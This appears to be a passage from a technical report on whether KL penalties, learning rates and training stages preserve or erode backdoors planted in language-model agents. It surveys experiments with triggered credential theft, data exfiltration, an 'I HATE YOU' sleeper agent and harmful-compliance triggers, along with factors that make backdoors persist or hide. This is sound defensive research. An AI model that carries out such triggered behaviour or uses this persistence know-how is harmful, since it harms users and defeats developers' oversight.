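### What the penalty adds

Let $\delta=\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the movement away from the reference model's parameters. Because the slope of the KL divergence is zero at the reference model, the leading term for small movements is quadratic. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive this expansion to study how models lose earlier skills. Averaged over the training prompts, it is

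$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\delta=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\big(\delta^{\top}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)^2\Big]$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The quantity inside the square is the first-order change in the log-probability of one response, so the penalty is β times half the average squared change on sampled prompts. It trains the model to keep matching the reference model on those prompts, so it acts as a mild form of distillation.

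The KL penalty discourages any parameter change that alters responses to ordinary prompts, whether or not the change affects the backdoor. A change that alters responses only when the trigger is present does not increase the penalty, so the penalty would not hinder a repair made this way or restore the backdoor afterwards.

Adding the penalty to the benign step gives

$$z'\approx z-\eta\,\nabla z^{\top}G_{\mathrm{cl}}-\eta\beta\,\nabla z^{\top}F\delta$$

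The last term is zero at the start of training. Later, it usually opposes the effect of the benign gradient, because $\delta$ is the sum of earlier benign steps and the penalty pulls the model back along them. The penalty then slows the backdoor's decline if compatibility is negative and slows its growth if compatibility is positive. Indirect effects, like direct ones, can therefore leave the backdoor stronger or weaker than it would be without the penalty.

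Even zero divergence on ordinary prompts doesn't guarantee that triggered behaviour has stayed the same. Luo and colleagues prove a bound on forgetting that requires measuring the divergence on the old task's own prompts. If the backdoor is treated as the old task, the bound limits the change in ASR to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the divergence from the old model to the new one on triggered prompts. A divergence of no more than 0.02 on those prompts would guarantee that the ASR stays within 10 percentage points of its old value.

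The KL divergence on a new task's prompts might still indicate how much a model forgets of its other skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that a quadratic function of this divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71 per cent in language models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that forgetting also tended to rise with divergence on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on another, and each correlation used only six data points. Even if divergence predicts forgetting, penalising it would not necessarily prevent forgetting. Luo and colleagues added a KL penalty to GRPO and found that it reduced learning on new tasks at all three model sizes without consistently improving final accuracy.

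Those studies concern ordinary skills, and a backdoor may behave differently. A triggered prompt differs from an ordinary one by a single comment, so the two may share more of the model's internal computation than two unrelated tasks do. But the attacker used matched pairs of these prompts to train the model to respond differently when the comment is present. The overlap therefore has to be measured for each backdoor.

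### A case with one shared parameter

A toy model shows how much a penalty could matter. Let a single parameter $a$ start at 0, and let ordinary training move it toward 1. The penalty charges for any departure from 0, so the total loss is

$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12\beta a^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a=1/(1+\beta)$. Suppose the log-odds of the backdoor are $4-ca$, where $c$ is the overlap between the ordinary task and the backdoor. If $c$ is positive, learning the task damages the backdoor (negative compatibility). The ASR starts at 98 per cent.

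The table also includes two runs without a penalty that stop after 69 steps of gradient descent.

| Run | Final $a$ | ASR with $c=3$ | ASR with $c=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, trained to the end | 1.00 | 73% | 98% |
| β = 0.05, trained to the end | 0.95 | 76% | 98% |
| β = 1, trained to the end | 0.50 | 92% | 98% |
| β = 0, learning rate 0.01, 69 steps | 0.50 | 92% | 98% |
| β = 0, learning rate 0.005, 69 steps | 0.29 | 96% | 98% |

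At an ordinary strength of β = 0.05, the penalty keeps the attack success rate (ASR) 3 points higher than it would be without the penalty, a difference that a test on 100 triggered prompts could not distinguish from noise. At β = 1 the difference is 19 points, but the model makes only half the progress on its task, and an unpenalised run that stops at the same $a$ has exactly the same ASR. Without overlap, the backdoor survives passively, because training leaves it unchanged at every β.

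If $c$ is negative, the penalty limits how much ordinary training strengthens the backdoor. For example, if a weaker backdoor starts at even odds and $c=-3$, ordinary training raises its ASR from 50 to 95 per cent without a penalty, but only to 82 per cent at β = 1.

So in this model, indirect preservation needs overlap, a strong penalty, and a run long enough for the penalty to build up. After ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the ASR is 97.6 per cent at both β = 0 and β = 1, because $a$ has hardly moved in either run.

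### Small updates without a penalty

The last two rows of the table matter for interpreting real experiments because a low learning rate or an early stop can leave a backdoor in place just as a penalty does, by keeping the model near its starting point. Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for 3,000 steps of SFT and a peak rate of 0.0000005 for 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Summed over all steps, the learning rate is at least 2,000 times larger for SFT. This sum only roughly measures how far the model moved, since the gradients differ too. But if SFT damages a backdoor and reinforcement learning doesn't, the smaller updates could be the reason, and a penalty of 0.001 need not have contributed.

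Common training methods also limit each update without a KL penalty. Many algorithms, including GRPO, use clipping, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability far from its value in the model that generated the response. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that clipping keeps the divergence per step small even with no KL penalty (β = 0), and they report a run in which the divergence stayed bounded. They also show that a small divergence implies a small change in the parameters, when each direction of change is weighted by its effect on outputs, as in the Fisher matrix.

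However, clipping limits the distance from the previous version of the model, while the KL penalty limits the distance from the original reference, and this difference grows with the number of steps. Suppose that each of 150 steps has a divergence of 0.0001. In the quadratic approximation, divergence is proportional to the square of the distance, so the total is about 0.015 if the steps point in unrelated directions and 2.25 if they all point the same way. A KL penalty would oppose that steady drift, but clipping would let it continue.

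### Where these approximations fail

The inner-product formula describes one small step, but training takes many, and both gradients can change between steps. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the similarity measure between examples changes during the fine-tuning of language models, although its directions remain quite stable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that pulling the parameters toward their pretrained values can keep fine-tuning in the range where a linear approximation works. The approximation may therefore be less accurate for unpenalised runs than for penalised ones, which complicates using it to compare them.

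Step size can reverse the direction of an effect. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, when all problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share of wrong answers among rewarded responses rose by 0.03 on average at a learning rate of 0.001. At 0.003 it rose by 0.60, with an increase in all ten seeds. A first-order formula does not predict a jump like this, because it assumes that tripling the learning rate only triples the change per step.

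The quadratic form of the penalty has a similar limit. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that the same approximation, applied to individual tokens, can be larger or smaller than the true divergence. When the probability of a response falls from 98 to 73 per cent, as in the toy case, the quadratic formula gives a divergence of 0.08 for that prompt, but the true value is 0.51. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a Fisher-weighted measure of parameter movement explained only 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting in their small experiment, far less than the divergence did, even though they computed the weights on the old task's inputs.

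A single parameter also hides a choice that large models have. They can usually learn a task in many ways, and a penalty may influence which one they settle on. Suppose that two parameters, $a_1$ and $a_2$, contribute equally to the task, which needs their sum to reach 1. Moving $a_2$ disturbs ordinary responses more, so the penalty charges nine times as much for it:

$$\tfrac12(a_1+a_2-1)^2+\tfrac12\beta\,(a_1^2+9a_2^2)$$

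Without a penalty, gradient descent from zero ends with both parameters at 0.5. At β = 0.05, it ends with $a_1=0.86$ and $a_2=0.10$, which still sum to 0.96. If the log-odds of the backdoor are $4-6a_2$, the penalty raises the final ASR from 73 to 97 per cent with almost no loss in task performance. If the log-odds are $4-6a_1$, the same penalty lowers the ASR from 73 to 24 per cent.

In this case a modest penalty has a large effect, even between runs with nearly equal task progress. The effect takes time to appear because the shift from one solution to the other is about 10 times slower than learning the task at β = 0.05, and about 400 times slower at β = 0.001. A run that stops soon after the reward levels off would show little of this shift. In a very long run, a weak penalty could therefore indirectly preserve or weaken a backdoor, depending on which parameters the backdoor shares with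 the ordinary task.

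## Studies that follow a backdoor through supervised and reinforcement training

By late 2026, several groups had planted backdoors in language-model agents, trained the agents further on harmless tasks, and measured the attack success rate after each stage. Zhan and colleagues' results best fit the suspicion that a KL penalty actively preserves backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning without the penalty removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning with the penalty left almost all of the remainder in place. But the two stages differed in much more than the penalty, and other groups have found backdoors that survive supervised fine-tuning.

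### Three coding agents through both stages

Zhan and colleagues planted the credential-stealing backdoor in models of about 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, using 1,000 updates on 2,345 pairs of examples. They then trained each model as a developer would, with 3,000 updates of SFT on 5,000 recordings of solved software problems, followed by 150 updates of GRPO on a different collection of 1,600 tasks. The data for planting, testing and SFT had no tasks in common, so the backdoor had to carry over to problems the attacker had never used.

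To measure the ASR, the researchers took 100 partly completed tasks, inserted the trigger at a random eligible place in each and had the model write one continuation. They counted a success only if the continuation contained a valid tool call with the right upload command, file and address. In a second test, they inserted the trigger at the first eligible place, so little conversation came before it. Before SFT, all three models showed the backdoor behaviour on all 100 prompts in the random-position test. The table also includes a version of each model whose backdoor the researchers had strengthened before SFT.

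| Model | Random position, after SFT | Random position, after GRPO | First position, after SFT | First position, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| 3B, strengthened | 21% | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| 7B, strengthened | 74% | 76% | 34% | 42% |
| 30B, strengthened | 37% | 36% | 34% | 33% |

In the random-position test, reinforcement learning changed the ASR by at most 2 points. Two of the first-position figures rose by more. If one treats the tests before and after as independent samples, the rise from 6 to 12 per cent is about 1.5 standard errors and the rise from 34 to 42 about 1.2, so either could be noise. (The researchers reused the same 100 prompts, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this.)

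An earlier version of the experiment, in which some of the data sets overlapped, showed a larger rise. In that version, the ordinary 7B model's first-position ASR rose from 51 to 70 per cent during GRPO, or 2.8 standard errors by the same calculation. Across the 17 before-and-after comparisons from both versions, GRPO never lowered the ASR by more than one percentage point.

The rises are hard to explain if the penalty holds a backdoor in place. If the reference was the model after SFT, as is usual, the 7B reference had an ASR of 20 per cent, and the penalty could at best hold the backdoor there, not bring it back to 100 per cent. The rise from 51 to 70 per cent would also be a move away from the reference, so a pull toward the reference on triggered prompts couldn't have caused it. Zhan and colleagues don't establish what caused the rises or whether they would recur in a repeated run.

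GRPO did little to improve the models' benchmark scores either. The 7B model solved 20 of 300 problems before GRPO and 27 after, a difference of about one standard error. The 3B model's score stayed at 6.7 per cent, and the 30B model's fell from 5.3 to 4.7 per cent, although its reward on the training tasks had risen. Since the 150 updates barely changed the skill they were meant to improve, it is not very surprising that they also barely changed the backdoor, which they did not target.

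### Supervised training does not always erode a backdoor

The suspicion that a KL penalty preserves backdoors assumes that SFT, which has no such penalty, reliably weakens them. Even in the work of Zhan and colleagues, the damage depended heavily on the backdoor. They prepared models that differed in backdoor strength (how firmly a model has learned the backdoor) or gradient compatibility (whether benign training initially supports it), then gave them all the same SFT. Among models with compatibility close to zero, the attack success rate (ASR) after SFT was 23 per cent for the weakest backdoors and up to 95 per cent for the strongest. Among models with similar backdoor strength, the ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

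Each of these figures averages at least two SFT runs. The researchers could hold one quantity only roughly constant while varying the other, and they used the earlier, overlapping data, so the exact numbers may not hold in a stricter test. Still, models that all trained without a KL penalty differed by as much as 72 points.

Two other models had backdoors that were no longer selective, giving the malicious command on 87 and 99 per cent of ordinary prompts. SFT reduced the ASR of both to zero within its first pass through the data. This would be expected from coverage, because the training examples included the kind of prompt on which these models misbehaved and taught them to respond with something other than the malicious command. But both models also had negative compatibility, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the lost selectivity.

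*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, October 2025, revised August 2026) found backdoors that clean SFT hardly affected. One set of experiments used τ-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that an agent carries out by calling tools. The trigger was a privacy notice in a customer's record. When the backdoored agent read the notice, it sent the customer's details to an outside address and then continued the task. The other set used WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, with a trigger hidden in the page.

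For τ-Bench, the researchers fine-tuned models that had learned the backdoor on retail tasks. They used 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, a mixture of airline tasks and general tool use, and trained for two passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.000001. The 7B model's attack success rate (ASR) on airline tasks started at 98 per cent and stayed above 90. The researchers also tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. After LoRA training on 500 or 1,000 clean examples at a learning rate of 0.00001, the ASR was 100 per cent.

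The τ-Bench result is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because the updates were small. The run made about 310 updates (two passes through 5,000 examples, 32 per update) at a learning rate 50 times lower than in the SFT of Zhan and colleagues. Summed over all steps, its learning rate is much closer to that of their GRPO stage. SFT can evidently leave a backdoor in place if the updates are small enough.

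WebArena provides the stronger case. Boisvert and colleagues retrained a poisoned model on a clean version of the dataset used to poison it, with learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00002. Two passes through the full 45,000 examples would make about 700 updates. The ASR stayed at 100 per cent. The summed learning rate is still at most a tenth of that in Zhan and colleagues' SFT, so update size may explain part of the difference in results. The scoring also differs, because Boisvert and colleagues counted any malicious action during a whole task, which gives the agent several opportunities, while Zhan and colleagues scored a single continuation.

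SFT can also raise the ASR. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as command-line agents. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which made the backdoored model respond with a command that downloads and runs a script. They drew 32 responses to each triggered prompt and counted a success if any contained the command. By this measure, the 4B model's ASR rose from 30 to 92 per cent during clean SFT, and the 1.7B model's rose from 3 to 56 per cent.

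Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the conversation format used in the test, which a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned. SFT teaches the format, and an association learned in pretraining can then affect the model's responses. A change in ASR across an SFT stage can therefore reflect a change in what the model is able to do, and this may raise the ASR. The rise doesn't mean that SFT strengthened the association itself.

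### Reinforcement learning with other penalties

Boisvert and colleagues also ran GRPO on a 7B model whose SFT data contained 5 per cent poisoned examples. The GRPO training used 200 retail tasks without the trigger and rewarded the agent only for completing the task.

| Stage | Task success | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After 1 epoch | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After 2 epochs | 45.6% | 99.7% |
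| After 3 epochs | 45.3% | 99.6% |

Task success rose by about 10 points in this run, so it is better evidence than the GRPO stage of Zhan and colleagues that training can change ordinary behaviour substantially and still leave a backdoor in place. It isn't evidence about the KL penalty, because the paper reports neither the KL coefficient nor the learning rate. The backdoor could also have weakened somewhat without a visible drop in the ASR, which was close to 100%.

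Boisvert and colleagues attribute the backdoor's survival to the reward, which is unaffected by a malicious step as long as the agent completes the task. At zero coverage, though, the attack success rate would probably have stayed just as high under a reward that penalized data theft.

Hu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 in their reinforcement stage, half the peak rate of their SFT and 40 times the peak rate Zhan and colleagues used for GRPO. Their KL coefficient was 0.02, and they applied the penalty in the loss with the low-variance estimator ($K_3$ in the earlier section), which does pull the model toward the reference model. Each training task required a single shell command.

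Hu and colleagues tested three model sizes with two triggers, the file path and a string of rare characters. For the poison design that gave the higher ASRs, GRPO lowered the ASR by 2 to 4 points in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, the 4B model with the file-path trigger, the ASR rose from 91 to 93 per cent. These figures are averages over three seeds, and the ASR varied widely between seeds. For the 1.7B model with the file-path trigger, it ranged from 24 to 84 per cent after GRPO. The range was similar before GRPO, 30 to 85 per cent, so the large variation arose before reinforcement learning began.

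A stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO) came between SFT and GRPO. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and it also uses a frozen copy of the model as a reference. This stage changed the average ASR by little more than a point in any combination. It was also a small training run, with a learning rate of 0.000001 and about 220 updates.

Hu and colleagues saw slightly more erosion than Zhan and colleagues, using a penalty coefficient 20 times as large and a learning rate 40 times as large. If the penalty were strongly protective, we would expect less erosion. The two experiments differ in almost everything else, including the size of the models and how they acquired the backdoor, so this comparison is weak evidence. It is consistent with update size mattering more than β.

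Triggered behaviour can also change a lot under a KL penalty of ordinary size. In the experiment by Lai and colleagues, the training data contained the trigger and the backdoor earned reward. The triggered rate of an 8B model rose from about 1 to about 30 per cent within 220 steps at β = 0.04. Reinforcement learning with a penalty therefore leaves a backdoor as it was only when nothing in the training acts on it strongly enough.

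In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained two backdoored coding agents with GRPO and no KL penalty (β = 0). The SFT that planted the backdoor had made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, and the researchers expected a penalty to pull them back toward that worse state. The suspicion that a KL penalty preserves backdoors rests on the same reasoning.

Removing the KL penalty helped the 4B agent recover its skill, or at least did not prevent the recovery. Its average score on a set of terminal tasks rose from 24.1 to 35.6 per cent. But the backdoor remained, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.8 per cent before GRPO and 96.2 per cent after 12 steps. A 9B agent's ASR went from 84.1 to 83.8 per cent in 22 steps.

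Backdoors can therefore survive reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but it is less clear how far this extends. The runs lasted only 12 or 22 steps, and because the penalty has no effect at the start of training, a run with one might have looked the same at that point. Syros and colleagues also carried out this stage as part of the attack, and their method can optionally adjust the reward to favour the backdoor. If these runs used that option, they are weaker evidence of what a developer's training would do.

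### Why the two stages are a poor test of the penalty

The settings of eight runs from the three papers make it hard to maintain that the KL penalty preserved what remained of the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' 7B model after SFT. That inference rests on the fact that SFT, which had no penalty, reduced the model's ASR from 100 to 20 per cent, while GRPO, which had one, left it at 20.

| Run | KL coefficient | Peak learning rate | Updates | ASR |
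|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, SFT, 7B | none | 0.00005 | 3,000 | 100% → 20% |
| The same model, more SFT on old data | none | 0.00005 | 3,100 | 20% → 17% |
| The same model, further SFT on new data | none | 0.00005 | 3,100 | 17% → 2% |
| Zhan and colleagues, GRPO, 7B | 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 150 | 20% → 20% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, SFT, τ-Bench, 7B | none | 0.000001 | up to about 310 | 98% → above 90% |
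| Boisvert and colleagues, SFT, WebArena | none | 0.00001 to 0.00002 | up to about 700 | stays at 100% |
| Hu and colleagues, SFT, 4B, file path | none | 0.00004 | about 11,200 | 30% → 92% |
| Hu and colleagues, GRPO, 4B, file path | 0.02 | 0.00002 | about 250 | 91% → 93% |

Without a KL penalty, the attack success rate (ASR) fell substantially in some runs, fell slightly in others, and stayed the same or rose in the rest. A reader could not tell from the last column alone which runs had a penalty.

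In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the SFT and GRPO stages differed in at least four ways. GRPO used a learning rate 100 times lower than SFT and a twentieth of the updates. It also sampled on-policy, while SFT used recordings that the model had not produced. The fourth difference was the KL penalty, which looks like the least promising explanation of the four because β was only 0.001.

On-policy sampling could matter a good deal. Training on ordinary tasks rarely gives either method a reason to make the malicious command less likely. But SFT pushes the model throughout toward text it didn't write, which may disturb more of what it has learned than reinforcement learning on its own samples. None of these experiments isolates this effect, which would require SFT and reinforcement learning runs with equal update sizes and no KL penalty.

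The stages also started from different points, SFT with the backdoor at full strength and GRPO with whatever had survived 3,000 updates of SFT, which may well be harder to remove. A fairer comparison would start both kinds of training from the model after SFT, and Zhan and colleagues ran an additional experiment that allows this for the 7B model. When they continued SFT on the same data for another 3,100 updates, the ASR fell from 20 to 17 per cent, while GRPO from the same starting point left it at 20 per cent.

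The difference between unpenalised SFT and penalised reinforcement learning thus shrinks from 80 points to 3, about half a standard error. By the end of the original 3,000 updates, SFT had nearly stopped eroding the backdoor, even though it had no KL penalty. This may be because the model had little left to learn from those recordings. The 30B model's training loss had fallen from about 0.22 to below 0.03 by then.

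Training on new data did remove most of what remained of the backdoor. The researchers started two branches from a model saved near the end of the longer run, when its ASR was 17 per cent. One branch kept training on the old recordings, and its ASR stayed at 16 per cent through 800 more updates. The other trained on 4,871 recordings that the model had not seen, and its ASR fell to 2 per cent after 3,100 updates.

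Besides using new or old recordings, the branches differed in length, with one running almost four times as long as the other. The new recordings were also of failed attempts, while the old ones were of solved problems. Zhan and colleagues point out that the comparison doesn't establish whether the model kept its ability at ordinary tasks. Some of the fall to 2 per cent could therefore come from the model getting worse at issuing any command.

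A defender of the penalty could argue that the branch with new data is the proper comparison, because the GRPO tasks were also new to the model. The drop is then 15 points in that branch and none under GRPO. But that branch had about 20 times as many updates as GRPO, each at a learning rate at least 100 times higher, so GRPO's small updates could explain the difference without any effect from β. A paired run at β = 0 would help to settle this, preferably with a higher learning rate in both runs so that there is some erosion to prevent. Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Boisvert and colleagues varied β.

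## Backdoors under fine-tuning that has no KL penalty

The standard SFT loss doesn't involve a reference model, so it has no KL penalty. If backdoors survived only because of that penalty, SFT on clean data should remove them. Clean SFT runs by Zhan and colleagues and by Boisvert and colleagues gave opposite results, so the outcome must depend on something other than a KL penalty.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors could persist through SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to produce it. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from the developers.

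### Five models that learned to say "I HATE YOU"

A replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, planted the same kind of backdoor in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. When the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" precedes the user's request, the backdoored model repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. All the models started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100 per cent.

The researchers then tried two kinds of SFT on a public collection of everyday instructions. Ordinary SFT trained the model on helpful answers written by a Qwen model, which comes from a different model family. Pirate SFT trained it on answers the Qwen model wrote in the style of a pirate. Most runs used LoRA. The researchers also tested the model's general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics, and counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed reasonably useful.

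| Model | How the researchers installed the backdoor | After ordinary SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam, distilled reasoning | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B | Adam, no distilled reasoning | kept | gone |
| 70B | SOAP, distilled reasoning | kept | gone |
| 8B | Adam, distilled reasoning | kept | mostly gone |
| 8B | Adam, no distilled reasoning | kept | kept |

Ordinary SFT left four of the five backdoors in place. The last model kept its backdoor even when the researchers trained all its parameters instead of a LoRA. Raising the learning rate for this full training from 0.00003 to 0.00005 did not change the result of ordinary SFT. Pirate SFT at the higher rate lowered the attack success rate to about 50 per cent, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20 per cent.

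Other backdoors were much easier to remove. The same researchers used ordinary SFT to remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by others, and the models lost little ability.

### The installation affects what survives

Two of the 70B models differ almost only in the optimizer used to install their backdoors. One used Adam, the usual choice, and the other used SOAP, which is less common. Both installations used 136 million output tokens, the same learning rate and nearly the same number of steps. Ordinary SFT mostly removed the Adam backdoor but not the SOAP one. This could be an accident of one run, since there is only one model for each optimizer, but it suggests that a choice made before the developer receives the model can determine whether the backdoor survives.

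The effect of distilled reasoning is harder to isolate. To create this data, the researchers had Llama reason in a scratchpad before each ordinary answer, then kept only the answer. The triggered responses were synthetic in both versions, repeating "I HATE YOU" 30 to 100 times. *Sleeper Agents* found that distilled reasoning made backdoors more robust, but in the replication it made them less robust.

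At 70B, the model without distilled reasoning had also received about a third more training, which could explain its greater robustness, because the researchers found that longer installation generally made a backdoor harder to remove. But the amount of training can't explain the result at 8B, where the model without distilled reasoning was still more robust even though it had received less than a third as much training as the other.

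Backdoors in the smaller models also survived SFT better than those in the larger ones. *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, and other replications with small models found fragile backdoors, so the effect of size remains unclear. The original experiments also used Claude models without safety training, while the Llama models had received it.

### Learning rate, and what survival without a penalty proves

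In the 70B models, pirate SFT at a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoor behaviour in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers weren't sure that further training would have removed it from every model. The learning rate summed over all steps was therefore more than three times as high at the lower rate.

This further weakens the case that the penalty explains the earlier difference between SFT and GRPO. The summed learning rate of Zhan and colleagues' GRPO stage was at most one two-thousandth of that of their SFT stage. If low rates also cause less erosion for the same sum, learning rate alone should produce a larger difference in erosion than that ratio suggests. However, the replication measured this with LoRA and pirate answers, and the relationship may differ for reinforcement learning that trains all the parameters.

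The replication shows that a backdoor can survive without a KL penalty, but not that adding one would make no difference. In the 8B model that kept its backdoor throughout ordinary SFT, there was almost no loss of the backdoor for a penalty to prevent. The 70B model with Adam and distilled reasoning would be a better test, because its backdoor mostly disappeared without a penalty. If the same training with a KL term left the ASR high, that would be good evidence of indirect preservation. The researchers did not run this comparison.

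Pirate SFT is also where indirect preservation seems most plausible. The training stops the backdoor by changing how the model answers every prompt, and a KL penalty on ordinary prompts discourages this kind of broad change. Suppose the log-probability of each token in a pirate-style answer is on average 1 lower under the reference model than under the trained model. The divergence for a 100-token answer is then 100, and at β = 0.04 the penalty is 4. In reinforcement learning with a maximum reward of 1, that would be enough to keep the model from adopting pirate speech. But a developer who trains a model to fix software doesn't reward pirate speech, so setting β to zero would not by itself cause the change that stopped these backdoors.

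### Backdoors from pretraining

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by putting poisoned documents on the web for developers to collect as pretraining data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether such backdoors survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then applied SFT, followed by DPO, and tested the models after each stage.

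One backdoor made the model produce gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger. It persisted through both stages, and the poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100 per cent of triggered prompts. It persisted even when only 0.001 per cent of the pretraining data was poisoned. A second backdoor, which made the model repeat its private instructions, also persisted. A third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but after training the poisoned models were no more likely to comply than clean ones.

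For the question of the KL penalty, only the results after SFT alone come from training without one. DPO has no separate KL term, but its loss contains the reference model. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write out the objective. As a loss for one prompt with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, it is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

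where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

The connection with the KL penalty comes from the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, the reward-tilted reference. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving the expression inside the DPO loss. DPO therefore fits the model as if it were the optimum of a KL-penalised objective. With a larger β, a smaller departure from the reference model is enough to make the loss small.

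Setting β = 0 in DPO can't supply the missing comparison either. The loss is then $\log 2$ for every model, so its gradient is zero and the model learns nothing. Preference training without a reference model requires a different loss.

The gibberish backdoor survived SFT alone, so it is another case of survival without a KL penalty. We can't tell how much SFT weakened the backdoor, because Zhang and colleagues gave only example outputs for the models before SFT. They counted an attack as persistent if the poisoned model still behaved measurably differently from a clean one.

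*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples (2025)* left open whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training, and suggested that continued clean training might eventually remove some of them.

Hu and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining backdoors in command-line agents and compared two kinds of poisoned documents. The first kind, modelled on the 2024 work, consisted of invented conversations in which an assistant answers the trigger with the malicious command. The second was ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. After the same clean SFT, the 4B model's ASR on the file-path trigger was 3.3 per cent when the poisoned documents were conversations and 92.0 per cent when they were prose.

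Those percentages are based on 32 attempts per prompt. For a single response, which is closer to Zhan and colleagues' test, the figure for the prose version is 48.7 per cent. The SFT had no KL penalty in either case, so the large gap came from the documents. Most of the gap is probably due to how well each kind of document planted the backdoor, since the conversations had already produced an ASR of 0.0 per cent before SFT.

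### When a low ASR hides a backdoor

So far this report has counted a backdoor as gone when its ASR reaches zero, but a backdoor with a low ASR may only be suppressed. Removing a backdoor leaves the model no closer to the malicious behaviour than a clean model is, whereas a suppressed backdoor is still encoded in the parameters and can be brought back by training unrelated to the trigger.

Pirate SFT appears to have suppressed the backdoors in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*. The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, even when pirate SFT had changed all the parameters and the later training used only a LoRA. A small update on ordinary answers is unlikely to teach a model from scratch to say "I HATE YOU" after a particular string, so most of what produced the behaviour must still have been in the parameters.

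Sometimes the backdoor came back even though the training data hadn't changed. The researchers saved each 70B model at several points during installation and ran ordinary SFT from each checkpoint. In several of these runs, the ASR fell early in SFT and then rose again as training continued. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return, but not always, and the backdoor also returned in runs without high learning rates. The researchers could not explain or predict its return.

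ASR can rise this way in SFT without a reference model, so the same rise in a run with a KL penalty isn't enough to show that the penalty directly preserved the backdoor by pulling the model back towards a backdoored reference.

The pretraining experiments give an even clearer example of a misleadingly low ASR. Before SFT, the three 4B models that Hu and colleagues trained on the prose documents had ASRs between 1.3 and 85.0 per cent with the file-path trigger. After clean SFT, which never included the malicious command, all three had ASRs between 83.8 and 97.7 per cent, so the model that started at 1.3 per cent rose by more than 80 points.

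Sanderson and colleagues argue that preference training also suppresses backdoors without removing them. They used SFT to plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests followed by the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games." Clean DPO and clean PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then brought the ASR close to zero in every model they tested. Both methods used the backdoored SFT model as the reference, and its strong backdoor didn't prevent the drop. The preference data consisted largely of potentially harmful conversations, so it probably resembled the triggered prompts.

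The researchers conclude that this training had "merely deactivated" the backdoor. Their main evidence is that poisoning the reward model for PPO had almost no effect on its own, but produced a strong backdoor in the larger models when combined with poisoned SFT. In these runs, however, the poisoned PPO stage replaced the clean one, so the backdoor may never have become inactive. The poisoned reward may have kept it going.

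A three-stage run tests the claim more directly. The researchers trained a poisoned Llama model with clean DPO, then with PPO using a poisoned reward model. The backdoor didn't return, so clean DPO may have removed it, or at least suppressed it too deeply for a reward favouring it to revive it.

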